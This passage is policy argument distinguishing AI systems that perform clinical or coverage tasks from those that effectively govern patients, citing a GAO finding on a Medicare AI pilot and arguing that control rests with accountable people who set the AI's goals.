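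Adjusting a patient's insulin towards a target that the patient chose is a task. Deciding how much money a life is worth, for everyone an insurer covers, is much closer to governing, even if the AI applies the number to one patient at a time. Checking a request against Medicare's published rules is a task where the rules are clear, but where they are vague, whoever sets the AI's threshold for refusal is in effect writing the rest of them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, took a similar view of the pilot. It concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice launching the pilot substantially affected the rights and obligations of patients and providers, so CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress first.

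By this standard, a hospital could let an AI choose doses for thousands of patients without letting it govern them, provided that people accountable to those patients set the AI's goals and can change them. A doctor's signature on each dose wouldn't ensure such control, because a company could go from doing a task to governing patients by changing one number in its software while doctors still signed for every dose.
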